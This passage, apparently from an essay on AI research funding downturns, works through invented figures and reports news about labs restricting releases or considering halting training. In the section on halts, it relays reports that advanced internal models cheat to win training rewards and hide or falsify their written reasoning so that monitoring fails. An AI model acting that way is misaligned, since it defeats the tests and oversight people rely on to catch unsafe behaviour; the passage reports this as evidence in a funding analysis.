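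A company that sells a legal assistant may be counted as a narrow business even if it spends much of its money improving a general model. In the invented autumn, narrow work received 55 units and general-purpose work 35. If 20 of the 55 units paid for research on general models, the correct figures would be 35 for narrow work and 55 for general-purpose work. Funding for general-purpose work would then have fallen only 21 percent, too little to count as an autumn by the illustrative threshold. Researchers could publish a range, counting the doubtful projects first as narrow and then as general-purpose.

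### Falls caused by law or a halt to training

Funding could also fall because governments or companies decide that more powerful AI is too dangerous to build. This became more realistic in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes employees who no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. Those models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

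The employees' fears are partly about how the models learn. Developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at winning the reward by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

Neither company told Mills it would halt training. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and employees don't set the companies' budgets, so the report is evidence of a serious debate, not of a coming cut.

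A company can restrict a model's release without reducing research. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of possible cybersecurity risks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Anthropic reporting that same month that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased system for programming and producing data. Keeping models inside the company would eventually threaten research budgets if customers or investors became unwilling to pay. Mills mentions selling products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics, as one way around this. Sales of these narrow products would then pay for general-purpose research, and an analyst could easily mistake this for an autumn.

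A halt to training would cut research spending directly. If a lab that spends $10 billion a year on research, $6 billion of it on building larger models, stopped that work and moved $2 billion of the savings into research on controlling its existing models, its research budget would fall 40 percent, to $6 billion. If every funder did the same for three years, the drop in total spending would reach the illustrative threshold for a winter. A law that restricted only general-purpose models might instead push money into narrow ones and produce an autumn, even if no investor had lost interest in general-purpose AI.

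These falls would differ from a winter of disappointment in three ways. They would happen because models were too capable to control, whereas buyers left expert systems because the systems did too little. The signs would also come in a different order, with computing for large experiments dropping first, perhaps while customers were still buying and lenders were still offering good terms. And funding could recover quickly if researchers solved the safety problem or a legislature changed the law, because funders would already believe that the technology worked.

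That last difference would fade with time. A frontier lab would still owe money for computing it had promised to buy, its researchers might leave for other fields, and investors might not wait. A five-year halt could damage laboratories as much as the bust of the late 1980s did.

Companies may also misreport their reasons. A lab that can't raise money might describe a cut as a safety measure, while one facing new restrictions might blame the markets. Comparing funding for restricted and unrestricted work would help identify the cause. If a law covering only the largest models caused the cuts, research on smaller ones should keep its funding. If both lose funding at the same time, and labs in countries without such a law are cutting back too, the law is probably not the main reason.
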